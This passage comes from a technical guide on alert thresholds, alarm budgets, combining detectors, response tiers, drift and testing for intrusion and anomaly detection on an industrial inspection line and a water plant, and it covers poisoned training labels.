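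On the inspection line, lowering the false positive rate also improves precision more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 8.7 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

Without any detector, a photograph is already 99.99 per cent certain to be harmless. Acceptance by this detector raises the figure to 99.9995 per cent, which a vendor could truthfully advertise even though it mostly reflects how rare harmful photographs are.

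The figure of two attacks a day is a guess, and in a month without an attack all 6,000 or so alerts would be false. Because a plant doesn't know how often it is attacked, it can't reliably choose a threshold by aiming for a certain precision. It can measure how many harmless records a detector flags and how long people take to check them.

### From staff time to a threshold

Suppose an inspector needs three minutes for each alert to fetch the part, look at it and compare it with the gauge reading and the heatmap. If the plant can spare an hour a day, its alert budget is 20 a day, or 1 in 1,000 photographs. Engineers run the detector on recent photographs they trust and set the threshold at the score that 1 in 1,000 of those photographs exceed.

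This takes a lot of photographs, because a set of 1,000 would have only about one above the threshold, and another set of the same size might have none or three. Five days' production would have about 100, and that count would typically vary by only about 10 by chance.

The engineers then measure recall at the new threshold on simulated attacks. The recall figures in this table are invented, but a stricter threshold can never catch more attacks than a looser one.

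| False positive rate | Recall | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Precision | Checking time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 200 | 1.9 | 0.9% | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 70% | 20 | 1.4 | 6.5% | 64 minutes |
| 0.01% | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 29% | 8 minutes |

Loosening the threshold from 0.1 to 1 per cent adds nine hours of checking a day and catches one more altered part every two days, so each extra catch takes 18 hours of work. That may be worthwhile for brake parts, but probably not for printed logos.

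If the inspector still has only an hour, the looser threshold reduces the number of altered parts found from about 1.4 a day to about 0.2, because the inspector can check only 20 of the 202 alerts. Checking the highest-scoring alerts first would avoid this, but that amounts to using the stricter threshold.

The hour also has to cover every detector. Five detectors that each flag 1 in 1,000 photographs could produce 100 alerts a day. Engineers could give the largest share of the hour to the detector that catches the most attacks per alert, or to the one that guards against the most dangerous defect.

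### What alarm guidance allows

The process industries have two main references on how many alarms an operator should receive: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use engineering equipment. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets. An operator's console should average about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, on the reasoning that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. About two every ten minutes, or 288 a day, is "sub-optimal", and more than two is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and a console should be in flood less than 1 per cent of the time.

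At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the detector would raise 1.4 alerts every ten minutes, which exceeds the target even without any ordinary process alarms. Many consoles are already at or above the target. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes in normal operation. Limiting the detector to 20 alerts a day would add only 0.14 alerts every ten minutes.

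The targets have a fairly weak basis because, according to the magazine Chemical Engineering, they rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees. In simulator tests that Chemical Processing describes, refinery operators and pipeline controllers spent 19 to 26 seconds on each alarm, and a backlog formed only at 30 alarms every ten minutes. The targets may therefore be conservative. However, the people in the tests had no other work, and 26 seconds isn't long enough to fetch and examine a part. The targets may also change, since EEMUA published a new edition in 2024 and ISA has started revising its standard.

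The alerts can meet the target without being useful. Under this guidance, an alarm indicates a problem that needs the operator to act, but about 99 in 100 of the detector's alerts need no action beyond checking them. The plant should probably keep them in a separate queue from process alarms that need a response within minutes.

The software should also group related alerts. About 139 parts pass the camera every ten minutes, so a smear on the lens that makes the detector flag one photograph in ten would cause a flood of about 14 alerts in that time. A single message about the camera would be more useful. The software should still list the flagged parts, because an attacker could hide an altered part among them.

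### How false alarms affect people

Axelsson drew on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, and concluded that most operators would lose all faith in a device if half its alarms were false. He also repeated advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The paper's title comes from an interviewee who said that 99 per cent of the alarms were false but the team still had to look at them all.

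That figure is one person's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of those alarms were "benign triggers", in which the rule worked as written but the activity was legitimate. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

On the inspection line, a benign trigger might be oil left on the parts after routine maintenance. The detector correctly flags the photographs as unusual, so a more accurate detector wouldn't help, but a rule that accounts for the maintenance schedule might. Inspectors who close an alert should therefore record whether the detector made an error or found something real but harmless.

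Inspectors may find it hard to explain their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. Their decisions were right 83 per cent of the time, but they could rarely justify them correctly. If inspectors were 83 per cent accurate on both real and false alerts, then with 202 alerts a day they would treat about 34 harmless parts as attacks each day and dismiss one real attack every three days.

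### Requiring two detectors to agree

Suppose the line adds a second detector with the same recall and the same 1% false positive rate. If the two make mistakes independently, the chance that both flag a harmless photograph is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

| Rule | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 200 | 1.9 | 0.9% |
| Both must fire, independent mistakes | 2 | 1.8 | 47% |
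| Either may fire, independent mistakes | 398 | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| Both must fire, second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8% |

Two detectors that use the same photograph will probably share many false alarms, because glare or an unusual but defect-free part can affect both. Testing each detector separately can't reveal the overlap, so engineers have to measure it by running both on the plant's own data.

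They can run both detectors on ten days of trusted photographs. Each should flag about 2,000 of the 200,000. If their false alarms are independent, both will flag about 20 of the same photographs. An overlap of 1,000 would mean that the second detector repeats half of the first's false alarms. One day of photographs isn't enough because the expected overlap is only two. Detectors that use different instruments are likely to overlap less, but a worn press could still trigger both by changing a part's appearance and height.

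Engineers should also check whether the detectors miss the same simulated attacks. If they do, alerting when either one fires nearly doubles the false alerts without catching any more attacks.

If both detectors must fire to raise an alarm, an attacker needs to fool only the weaker one, but if either can raise it, the attacker has to fool both. A plant can use both rules by logging every part that either detector flags and holding only the parts that both flag.

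### Fixed limits, weighted scores and repeated evidence

A fixed limit on each score is easy to write and audit, but it doesn't account for scores just under the limit. A part with an explanation distance of 0.39 and a height residual of 2.9 passes the earlier rules, whose limits are 0.40 and 3, even though two scores that high may very rarely occur together.

A weighted score, such as the average of each score divided by its limit, can catch this part. Here the average is (0.39/0.40 + 2.9/3)/2 = 0.97, which an alert limit of 0.8 would flag. However, a normal score can cancel out a strange one. A part with an explanation distance of 0.62 and no height residual scores 0.78 and passes, so the plant should keep the fixed limits too.

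Engineers can choose better weights by calculating how much each alert changes the odds of an attack. The detector fires on 95 per cent of altered photographs and 1 per cent of harmless ones, so an alert multiplies the odds by 95. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000. One alert raises them to 95 to 10,000, and a second, independent alert raises them to about 9,000 to 10,000, which is the 47 per cent probability in the table. If the second detector repeats half of the first's false alarms, its alert multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The logarithms of these factors can serve as weights, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the factors. These weights depend on recall against simulated attacks and may be wrong for a new kind of attack.

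Sequential methods collect evidence over several records, as the cumulative-sum test does for sensor residuals. Suppose parts arrive in crates of 100, each from one supplier. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, a harmless crate produces one false alert on average and has a 0.34 per cent chance of producing five or more. If the plant investigates only crates with at least five alerts, it will get about 0.7 false crate alarms a day instead of 200 false part alerts. The rule would catch a crate with six altered parts about 99 per cent of the time.

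It would almost never catch a supplier who alters one part in each crate. The calculation also assumes that false alerts occur independently, but one oily crate could cause fifty of them.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for a similar problem in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting is risky if parts leave the plant before enough evidence arrives. The inspection line can avoid this risk by holding each crate until all 100 of its parts have passed the camera, which takes about seven minutes.

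### Matching the response to the evidence

Weak evidence can be enough for a response that does little harm and is easy to undo, but a response that interrupts production needs much stronger evidence and usually a person's approval.

| Response | Example trigger | Cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the record | One score above a low limit | Some storage space | Policy engine |
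| Send to a person | One score above the limit set by the alert budget | Three minutes of an inspector's time | Policy engine |
| Hold the part or crate | Two detectors with little overlap agree, or one crate has five alerts | Late delivery of good parts | Policy engine holds, a quality inspector releases |
| Freeze retraining | Someone finds a group of false labels or a stolen labelling account | The model adapts late to drift | Policy engine or model engineer freezes, the engineer resumes |
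| Restore an earlier model | The new model misses known cracks, or engineers confirm poisoning | The model loses recent improvements, and may be poisoned too | Model engineer and quality manager |
| Switch to a simpler controller or manual work | An independent measurement contradicts the model's inputs | Lower output and more human error | Shift supervisor |
| Stop the process | Danger to people or equipment | Lost production, and the hazards of stopping and restarting | Existing safety system or shift supervisor |

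Operators can freeze retraining on the inspection line on quite weak evidence, because its model is updated only once a month. A water-plant monitor that learns continuously can't stay frozen as long, because its false alerts may increase as the process drifts.

Returning to an earlier model is safe only if the engineers know when the poisoning began. They should also repeat the release checks on the older model, because the parts or the camera may have changed since it was last used.

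The plant should name the people who decide, and their deputies on every shift. This is especially important when another company does the monitoring. An analyst at one such company told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications. Other interviewees described pressure to report anything suspicious to the customer, so the plant may receive many weak alerts from a contractor who can't act on them.

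*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals by the training company SANS, found that 57 per cent had an incident response plan for industrial systems, but only 31 per cent kept site-level playbooks for cyber incidents. Over the previous year, only 12 per cent had added or expanded tools that automate responses in industrial systems, the lowest share for any technology in the survey.

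### When blocking causes the harm

Blocking a suspicious connection in a running plant can remove a reading or command that keeps the process safe, whereas in an office it often causes only a short interruption.

Security software can cause an overflow by blocking a true reading. In the water tank from the earlier examples, the base is 2 square metres and 1.8 cubic metres an hour more flows in than out. If the policy manager blocks a true high level reading because it looks false, the controller may keep using the last reading it accepted. If that reading is just below the level at which the controller closes the inlet, the inlet stays open, and the water rises 300 mm and overflows in 20 minutes.

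Stopping equipment can also be dangerous. Metal can solidify in a furnace, and a pump that stops suddenly can send a pressure surge down a pipe. Process engineers should define a safe state for each machine in advance, and the policy manager should request that state instead of cutting off signals. Safety devices, such as the float switch that closes the tank's inlet, should keep working whatever the policy engine decides.

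An attacker may also benefit from triggering a response on purpose, even when the detector works correctly. If the line stops for an hour whenever both detectors fire, a supplier could halt it by putting a conspicuous sticker on one harmless part, and the plant would lose about 830 parts of production each time. An attacker could also provoke a freeze on retraining and wait for drift to weaken the model, or force the plant back to an older model with a known weakness.

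The plant can reduce this risk by keeping automatic responses narrow, since an attacker gains much less from holding one crate than from stopping the line. A drastic response should also require evidence from a source that the same attacker is unlikely to control, such as an eddy-current probe or a measurement by hand. The plant could limit automatic holds per hour and call a supervisor when it reaches the limit. Further suspect parts should still go to storage, or the attacker could use up the limit and then send the altered parts through.

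Turning off automatic responses has risks too. Before attackers stole customers' card details from the US retailer Target in 2013, a new security tool detected their malware and raised an alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that staff in India passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. Most security teams avoid automatic decisions that might disrupt business, because they don't trust the alarms. That caution is reasonable, but the plant then depends on someone acting on the alarm.

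### How long a plant can work by hand

Few industrial security workers are confident that their plants could run manually for long. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS survey of 696 people in the field, published in November 2026. Only 15 per cent said they could fully sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without their central control system, 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent didn't know.

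The survey question was about losing the whole central control system. A plant that switches off one camera model still has its presses, belts and controllers, so more than 15 per cent could probably manage without it. The answers are also estimates. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools.

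Managers may be too optimistic. In a smaller SANS survey of security executives, everyone who answered expected production to continue if attackers compromised the company's office IT, and 62 per cent expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The question was different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But Zorz also reports that plant managers and frontline staff, who would do the manual work, were required to take part in only 58 per cent of the executives' incident exercises.

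Manual inspection would become a bottleneck. At 30 seconds a part, checking all 20,000 would take 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Even without breaks, three inspectors on each of three shifts could check at most 8,640 parts, or 43 per cent of normal output. The plant could slow the belt or store unchecked parts until more inspectors arrive. It could also use a simpler program that rejects any part with a dark line longer than a set length. That program has no training data for an attacker to poison, but it would reject more good parts, and paint could still hide a crack.

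Two days may not be long enough. According to Hinton, 31 per cent of the ransomware incidents in the survey put a facility or system out of action for 8 to 30 days. Poisoning might take less time to fix if the engineers have a clean model to restore. Otherwise, people will have to inspect the parts until a retrained model is ready.

The plant can test how well it would cope without the model by running a shift without it a few times a year. Engineers should mix known defective parts into the production, count how many the inspectors find, and measure how quickly the inspectors are working near the end of the shift. Different people should take part each time, since 68 per cent of the survey's respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

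The plan also needs a condition for returning to automatic inspection. The model could run alongside the inspectors, without controlling the reject arm, until it has found every known defective part in a full day's production. Someone other than the production manager should approve the return, because manual inspection cuts the line's output by more than half and the production manager will be under pressure to end it early.

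## How rule-based alerting fails and how to test it

An alert rule can run without errors and still be useless, because attackers change their methods, the plant changes, or the data behind the rule was wrong from the start. Some of these failures flood the alert queue, but others reduce the number of alerts, and operators will find those only by testing the rules.

### Rules that cover only known attacks

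A detector built from examples of past attacks may recognise only those attacks. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested for this problem in three published industrial detectors. These were a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between normal and malicious data; and a neural network that reads messages in sequence. The data came from a small gas pipeline rig with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22 per cent of its 274,628 network messages belonged to attacks, of 35 types in seven categories.

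Researchers usually test such detectors on a random share of the data, so every attack type in the test also appears in training. Kus and colleagues instead removed one attack type or one whole category from the training data, retrained the detector and measured its recall on the removed attacks.

The random forest's recall on commands that changed the controller's settings fell from 97.8 to 2.2 per cent. The neural network's recall on false commands to the pump and valve fell from 90.3 to 6.3 per cent. Both models still caught almost every attack in one category they hadn't trained on, probably because those attacks used message codes that never occur in normal operation, but the support vector machine caught only 54 per cent of them.

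Three attack types sent random pressure values, but all three detectors had much more trouble with one of them when it was missing from training. That attack's values, such as 7.52, were mostly within the normal range, while the other two sent values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹.

Precision hardly changed in any of these tests, so a team that judged its detector by whether its alerts were correct wouldn't have noticed the loss. At a plant, the first sign may be a customer returning a cracked part that has no alert in the log.

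Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, found that the random forest also needs many examples. Its recall was 98.7 per cent with the full training set of about 48,000 attack messages, but about 44 per cent with 5,000. Few plants could collect even 5,000 examples of attacks on their own equipment. The forest learned to detect one attack from three examples, probably because the attack used an unfamiliar message code. A written rule listing the permitted codes would catch that attack without any examples.

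Recent tests on other kinds of network show similar losses. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which used office-network traffic, a detector made of decision trees caught 10 per cent of port scans and 4 per cent of password-guessing attacks when it hadn't trained on them. Luck also affected the results, as one neural network caught 88 per cent of an unseen attack type in one training run and none in the other four. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) concerns groups of software agents that gather information together while each looks harmless. One detector's recall fell from 93.75 per cent on known tactics to 7.5 per cent on new ones, with no change in its false positive rate.

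Detectors that flag anything unusual don't necessarily do better. Two of them in the office-network study ranked unseen attacks well above normal traffic, but at the threshold the researchers used, they caught only 10.5 and 4.6 per cent of those attacks. High recall can also be misleading. In *Jev-IDS* (2026), a random forest caught every unseen attack, but about 40 per cent of its alerts were false. Nearly all of its alerts would be false at a plant, where attacks are much rarer.

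*CITADEL* (2026) describes an encouraging industrial result, a radio-jamming detector that caught 97.1 per cent of attacks across 15 scenarios left out of its training, with a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent. Jamming has to disturb the radio channel, which the detector measures, so it may be easier to detect than a false command that looks like a real one.

Adding rules about normal operation, such as permitted message codes and the tank balance, can catch attacks that the rules about known attacks miss. On the inspection line, a detector trained on stickers may miss a film of oil, but an eddy-current probe doesn't depend on how the supplier hid the crack.

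### Simple rules and easy test attacks

Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, tested how far rules about normal operation can go. They reviewed 70 published detectors, mostly neural networks, and then wrote four very simple ones. Each learns its limits from normal data, separately for every sensor, pump or valve, and raises an alert in one situation:

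- The value leaves its normal range.
- The value changes too fast.
- The value stays the same for an unusually short or long time.
- A value occurs too often or too rarely within a set period.

The last two apply only to signals with ten or fewer distinct values, such as a valve's position.

Together the four rules caught 27 of the 36 attacks on the SWaT water-treatment plant, and the range rule alone caught 23. Twelve complex detectors with published results for each attack caught 25 on average, although the best caught 32. Wolsing and colleagues then ran the rules and three complex detectors on three more datasets. The table also includes GeCo, which the same research group introduced in 2025.

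| Dataset | Attacks caught by the four simple rules | Best of three complex detectors | GeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 75% | 72% | 86% |
| WADI (water distribution) | 64% | 57% | 79% |
| WDT (water distribution) | 22% | 18% | – |
| HAI (power generation and storage) | 86% | 70% | 90% |

The 70 per cent on HAI is worth little, because that detector also flagged more than half of the normal readings.

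*GeCos Replacing Experts*, by Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, describes GeCo, which learns an equation to predict each signal from the others, much like the tank balance, and adds up the residuals over time. On SWaT it raised 4 false alarms, while the simple rules raised 18. It also caught all 14 attacks in the BATADAL water dataset without a false alarm, while the simple rules caught 10. A set of rules based on expert knowledge caught only 53 per cent of the SWaT attacks. The extra complexity therefore helped, though the researchers adjusted two of GeCo's settings for each dataset.

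*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also found that a simple method performed about as well as neural networks on one measure on SWaT. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that long predates deep learning, had a ranking score of 0.921, against 0.918 and 0.899 for two neural networks. Both networks did better on another measure in the same comparison.

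These results reflect the datasets as much as the rules. Wolsing and colleagues found that many of the SWaT attacks push a reading far outside its usual range, freeze it or make it jump. They don't consider this a flaw in the dataset, because real attackers can be just as crude. In an attack on a Florida water plant, for example, someone raised the sodium hydroxide setting about a hundredfold.

But a high score on such attacks doesn't show that a detector can catch a careful attacker. The simple rules let readings go past either end of the normal range by half its width. If a tank's level normally varies between 500 and 800 mm, the range rule accepts anything from 350 to 950 mm, and an attacker who knows this can report any level within those limits without raising an alert. The in-range pressure values that the pipeline detectors missed would also pass a range rule.

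A plant should install the simple rules first, since an operator can see at once which sensor caused the alert. A vendor offering a more complicated detector should then have to show which additional attacks it catches on the plant's own data.

### Limits overtaken by drift

Wolsing and colleagues excluded seven of SWaT's 51 signals from their test because those signals no longer behaved as they had during training. A working plant can't ignore that many signals as easily.

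Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured how badly drift can affect a fixed limit. They set the limit for each of five detectors at the value that 99 per cent of normal training residuals stayed below, so each detector should have flagged about 1 per cent of normal readings. On the later SWaT recording, four detectors flagged between 78 and 80 per cent, and the fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3 per cent.

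The usual response is to recalculate the limit from recent data. Shi and colleagues tried this on 15 combinations of detector and dataset, using a 12-hour window that moved forward every hour and pausing updates when alarms were frequent. Four combinations improved and the other eleven got worse, some only slightly. GeCo's ranking score on SWaT fell from 0.887 to 0.518, barely better than guessing. Updating the limit during a long attack can make the attack count as normal, as with the moving baseline at the water plant.

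Updating the reference only when the typical residual had changed worked better than never updating it or constantly updating it. The average ranking score was 0.809 with this policy, 0.751 with no updates and 0.759 with constant updates. To decide whether to update, the researchers took the median of a combined measure of the residuals for each hour, then the median of those hourly values. They kept the old reference if the result was less than 3 times its expected size and updated it if the result was more than 10 times that size. They made each decision after seeing the whole recording, which a live system can't do. The policy also did poorly in a small trial on a batch process, where only 5 of the 17 recommended updates helped.

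The inspection line can use the same idea. An ageing lamp can noticeably move the day's median explanation distance, but two altered parts among 20,000 can't. Drift is therefore a likely cause if the median rises along with the number of alerts, and less likely if only the highest scores rise. A large, sustained attack also moves the median, so a person should find the physical cause before approving a new limit.

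### Faults and attacks that look alike

*On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) points out that many industrial detectors watch a single feature, such as the timing of messages. Faults as well as attacks can change that feature. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports the group's simulation of a plant that replaces cables with radio links. Over cable, messages arrived about every 46 or 100 milliseconds, with a typical variation of less than 0.5 milliseconds. Radio interference left the averages about the same but raised the variation to more than 1.4 milliseconds.

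Suppose a rule flags any message that arrives more than 1.5 milliseconds early or late. If the timing errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the rule flags about 0.3 per cent of messages when the standard deviation is 0.5 milliseconds, and about 28 per cent when radio interference raises it to 1.4 milliseconds. An operator would probably see alerts from many unrelated devices that start and stop with the interference. Adding the radio's error count to the record would help to explain these alerts, though it wouldn't rule out deliberate jamming.

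Mistaking an attack for a sensor fault is harder to notice than the reverse. An attacker can freeze a level reading so that it looks like a sticking sensor, which technicians may see every month. They restart the sensor, the reading returns and they close the ticket. The warning sign is a run of faults for which nobody finds a broken part. A plant could send the third such ticket for the same device to the security team, and keep the readings from before each restart.

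More direct evidence also reduces confusion. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) compared 182 network security rules in six groups. In one group, rules that looked for the malicious behaviour itself raised significantly fewer alerts than rules that looked for an indirect sign of it. In another, rules that detected only successful attacks produced 36 per cent fewer false positives. On the inspection line, a cracked part labelled "good" is much more direct evidence of poisoning than a high explanation distance.

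### New ink or poisoned data

Suppose engineers on the inspection line check the month's 9,000 labelled photographs before retraining. They use the current model, which they trust, to measure how far each photograph's explanation is from the usual explanations for its label. In a normal month about 90 photographs exceed the limit, but this month 180 do.

The 90 extra alerts could have an innocent cause. The plant has been trying a new supplier's glossier ink for the logos on a tenth of its parts, and the ink's reflections may have changed which pixels influence the model. But an attacker who slipped in three photographs a day of cracked parts labelled "good", each with a blue dot, could also cause that many extra alerts. The engineers can't tell the two causes apart from the total, so they need other evidence.

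| Evidence | If the ink is the cause | If someone is poisoning the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ink on the parts behind the 90 extra alerts | Almost all have the new ink | About 9 do, unless the attacker chose those parts |
| Other photographs from the same lots | Many distances rise, including for photographs nobody labelled | Most distances stay the same |
| Region that most influenced the model | The printed logo | A crack or a small mark |
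| Labels from a second inspector | Agree with the first | Show cracked parts among the "good" ones |
| Accounts that entered the labels | The usual mix of operators | Perhaps one account or one shift |
| Hashes of the photographs | Match | May differ if someone edited the files |

The engineers can also test the new ink by printing 500 sound parts with it and photographing them on the line. Suppose 20 of these, or 4 per cent, exceed the limit. About 900 of the month's labelled photographs show the new ink, so about 36 of them should exceed it. Nine would have done so with the old ink, so the new ink explains only 27 of the 90 extra alerts, leaving 63 unexplained. If 55 of the trial parts had exceeded the limit, the ink could have explained all 90.

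Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out tampering with the data, because an attacker who knew about the ink could have waited for it. The second inspector should therefore look at all 180 photographs, which takes an hour and a half at 30 seconds each. Until then the plant can keep using last month's model.

Raising the limit until the number of alerts returns to normal would be a mistake, because it would reduce the alerts in either case and hide any poisoning. If the ink is the cause, the engineers can add the ink type to each record and build a separate reference for that ink from parts they have checked.

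### Several signals from one source

A rule that needs two signals to agree can fail when both depend on the same equipment or data, because an attacker who controls that source can change both. On the inspection line, if the height reading and the press settings both pass through the press controller, an intruder there can keep the height residual near zero. The defect score, the explanation distance and the blurred-copy test all use the same photograph, so someone who can replace the photograph can change all three.

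Duplicate sensors don't necessarily solve this. Kravchik and colleagues argue that duplicates protect against faults but not against targeted attacks, because they usually share a location, protection and a supplier.

This failure may go unnoticed until someone looks for it. Engineers can list the sensor, cable, controller, software and user account behind each field in the record. When considering an attacker who controls one of these, they can treat all the fields that depend on it as a single source. To check the list, they can disconnect one component at a time during maintenance and record which fields freeze or disappear. If two supposedly independent fields stop together, engineers should move one of them to separate equipment or stop counting their agreement as strong evidence.

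### Reference data that was already corrupted

Every limit in the earlier examples comes from data that engineers believed was normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary ways for attack data to get into such data. Someone may forget a label, misjudge when an incident began or merge the wrong files. An intruder may also alter the historian.

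One study added attack readings to SWaT data, equal to between 1 and 10 per cent of the normal readings, and trained 11 detectors on the result. Performance fell most for detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours, while several simpler statistical methods stayed fairly stable. A detector's results on clean data didn't predict how well it would withstand the added attack readings. Adding random noise to normal readings did much less harm, although the study tried only one strength of noise.

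Ozbek and colleagues set their thresholds with correctly labelled data. At a plant, mislabelled data could also affect the threshold. Suppose engineers set a limit that 1 per cent of 10,000 reference photographs exceed, but the 200 highest-scoring photographs show altered parts. The limit then falls at the median of the altered parts' scores, so about half of similar attacks will pass.

Unusually few alerts are a sign that the reference set contains altered photographs. With 200 of them, the inspection line would get almost no alerts instead of the expected 200 a day. With 50, the detector would still catch similar attacks, but false alerts would fall to about 100 a day. Before using a new limit, an inspector should look at the 200 or so highest-scoring reference photographs. Engineers can also calculate a separate limit for each of several months and investigate if one differs greatly from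 the others.

### Conflicting and outdated rules

Many rules become outdated because a temporary exception is never removed. Suppose glossy steel from supplier B causes false alerts in March, and the quality team exempts supplier B's parts from the explanation check for two weeks. If nobody removes the exception, the supplier can put stickers on parts in September without triggering that check. A forgotten exception shows up as a supplier, camera or shift that no longer produces any alerts.

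An end date in the rule prevents this:

```rego
glossy_steel_exception if {
    input.supplier == "B"
    input.photographed_on >= "2026-03-02"
    input.photographed_on < "2026-03-16"
}
```

The rule uses the date of the photograph, not today's date, so engineers get the same answer when they replay old records. The date should come from the camera's signed record, since an attacker who could change the date could make the exception apply again.

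Some conflicts between rules don't cause an error in the policy engine. For example, the maintenance team might mute gauge alerts during tool changes, while a security rule holds a crate only if the gauge and the camera both raise an alert. Each rule works as written, but together they keep the system from holding any crate during a tool change. It is safer to mute only the message to the operator and leave the score in the record.

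Each rule should have an owner, a written reason, a review date and at least one sample record that must trigger it. If a rule hasn't fired for six months, running its sample record will show whether it still works.

### A test procedure

The plant can build its tests from simulated attacks and its own archive. The steps below use the inspection line as an example, but most also apply to the water plant.

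1. Leave out whole attack types. Engineers train the detectors and choose the limits without one type, such as oil films, and then test on it. They repeat this for every type. Leaving out a single variant is too easy, because similar ones remain. In the pipeline study, most attacks that changed the controller's settings were still detectable when only one type was missing, but not when the whole category was. Each test also needs several training runs with different random starting points, and the report should include the worst.

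2. Replay months of normal operation. Three months gives 1.8 million photographs, and the period should include maintenance, a change of supplier and some broken sensors. If only a rule has changed, the policy engine can go through the saved scores in about half an hour. If the model has changed, the detectors have to compute new scores.

3. Inject known tampering without telling the operators. The quality manager and a safety engineer should know the plan, and someone at a later station should have a list of the altered parts so that none leaves the plant. At the water plant, testers should change only the copy of the readings that goes to the monitor, so that the controllers still act on true values. Afterwards the engineers must remove the test records from the training data.

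4. Let people who know the rules try to get past them. They should have the rule file, the limits and a copy of the model, because tests against attackers without this knowledge often give flattering results. Their access should match that of a particular attacker. Someone playing the supplier can alter parts but can't edit photographs.

5. Remove each input field in turn and check that the part goes to review. The testers should also send the previous part's score again, since an old but ordinary-looking value will pass a rule that checks only for missing ones.

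6. Repeat the tests after every change to a model or rule. Software can run most of the first, second and fifth steps overnight. The other two take people's time, so a small change might get a few injected parts and a day of attempted evasion, with a longer exercise once or twice a year.

### What to measure

Each test report should give recall by attack type, false alerts per day, time to detection and the harm done before detection. This table shows invented results for the inspection line. In the last row, each attack is a campaign that adds three false labels a day.

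| Attack | Detected | Median time to detection | Harm before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker over a crack | 27 of 30 | 4 minutes | 3 cracked parts passed |
| Oil film over a crack | 12 of 30 | None, since most went undetected | 18 cracked parts passed |
| False labels from one account | 8 of 10 | 6 days | Typically 18 false labels |

The overall recall of 67 per cent hides the plant's weakness against oil. Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Poster*, found the same problem when they compared four industrial detectors on the WDT dataset. GeCo had the best overall score, 0.62 out of 1, while a detector based on message timing scored only 0.20. But on denial-of-service attacks, which overload a device with messages, the timing detector scored 0.87 and GeCo 0.55. The researchers suggest choosing detectors according to the attacks other plants are reporting, but acknowledge that switching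 to a specialised detector could make it easier to miss other attacks.

Recall should count attacks, not readings. In Wolsing and colleagues' SWaT test, the rate rule caught 25 of the 36 attacks, but its per-reading recall rounded to zero because it raised an alert only when a value jumped. A detector can also score well by accident if one long alarm covers several attacks, so the test results should include how long alarms last.

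Detecting 27 of 30 stickers is consistent with a true recall of about 73 to 98 per cent. For false alerts, the plant needs to know the count on the worst day as well as the average, because an average of 20 a day could include one day with several hundred.

Time to detection should be measured from the start of the attack until a person or an automatic response acts on the alert. Missed attacks have to stay in the calculation, because if the engineers left out the 18 undetected oil films, the median for the other 12 might look excellent.

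A test needs to measure harm in a unit that suits the process, such as cracked parts shipped, false labels added or litres spilled. The GeCo paper mentions an attack on a water facility in Texas in which tanks overflowed for up to 45 minutes before anyone noticed. In the tank from the earlier examples, inflow exceeds outflow by 1.8 cubic metres an hour, so 45 minutes of overflow would spill 1,350 litres. A test that records only whether the attack was detected would score detection after that spill the same as an alert before any water was lost.
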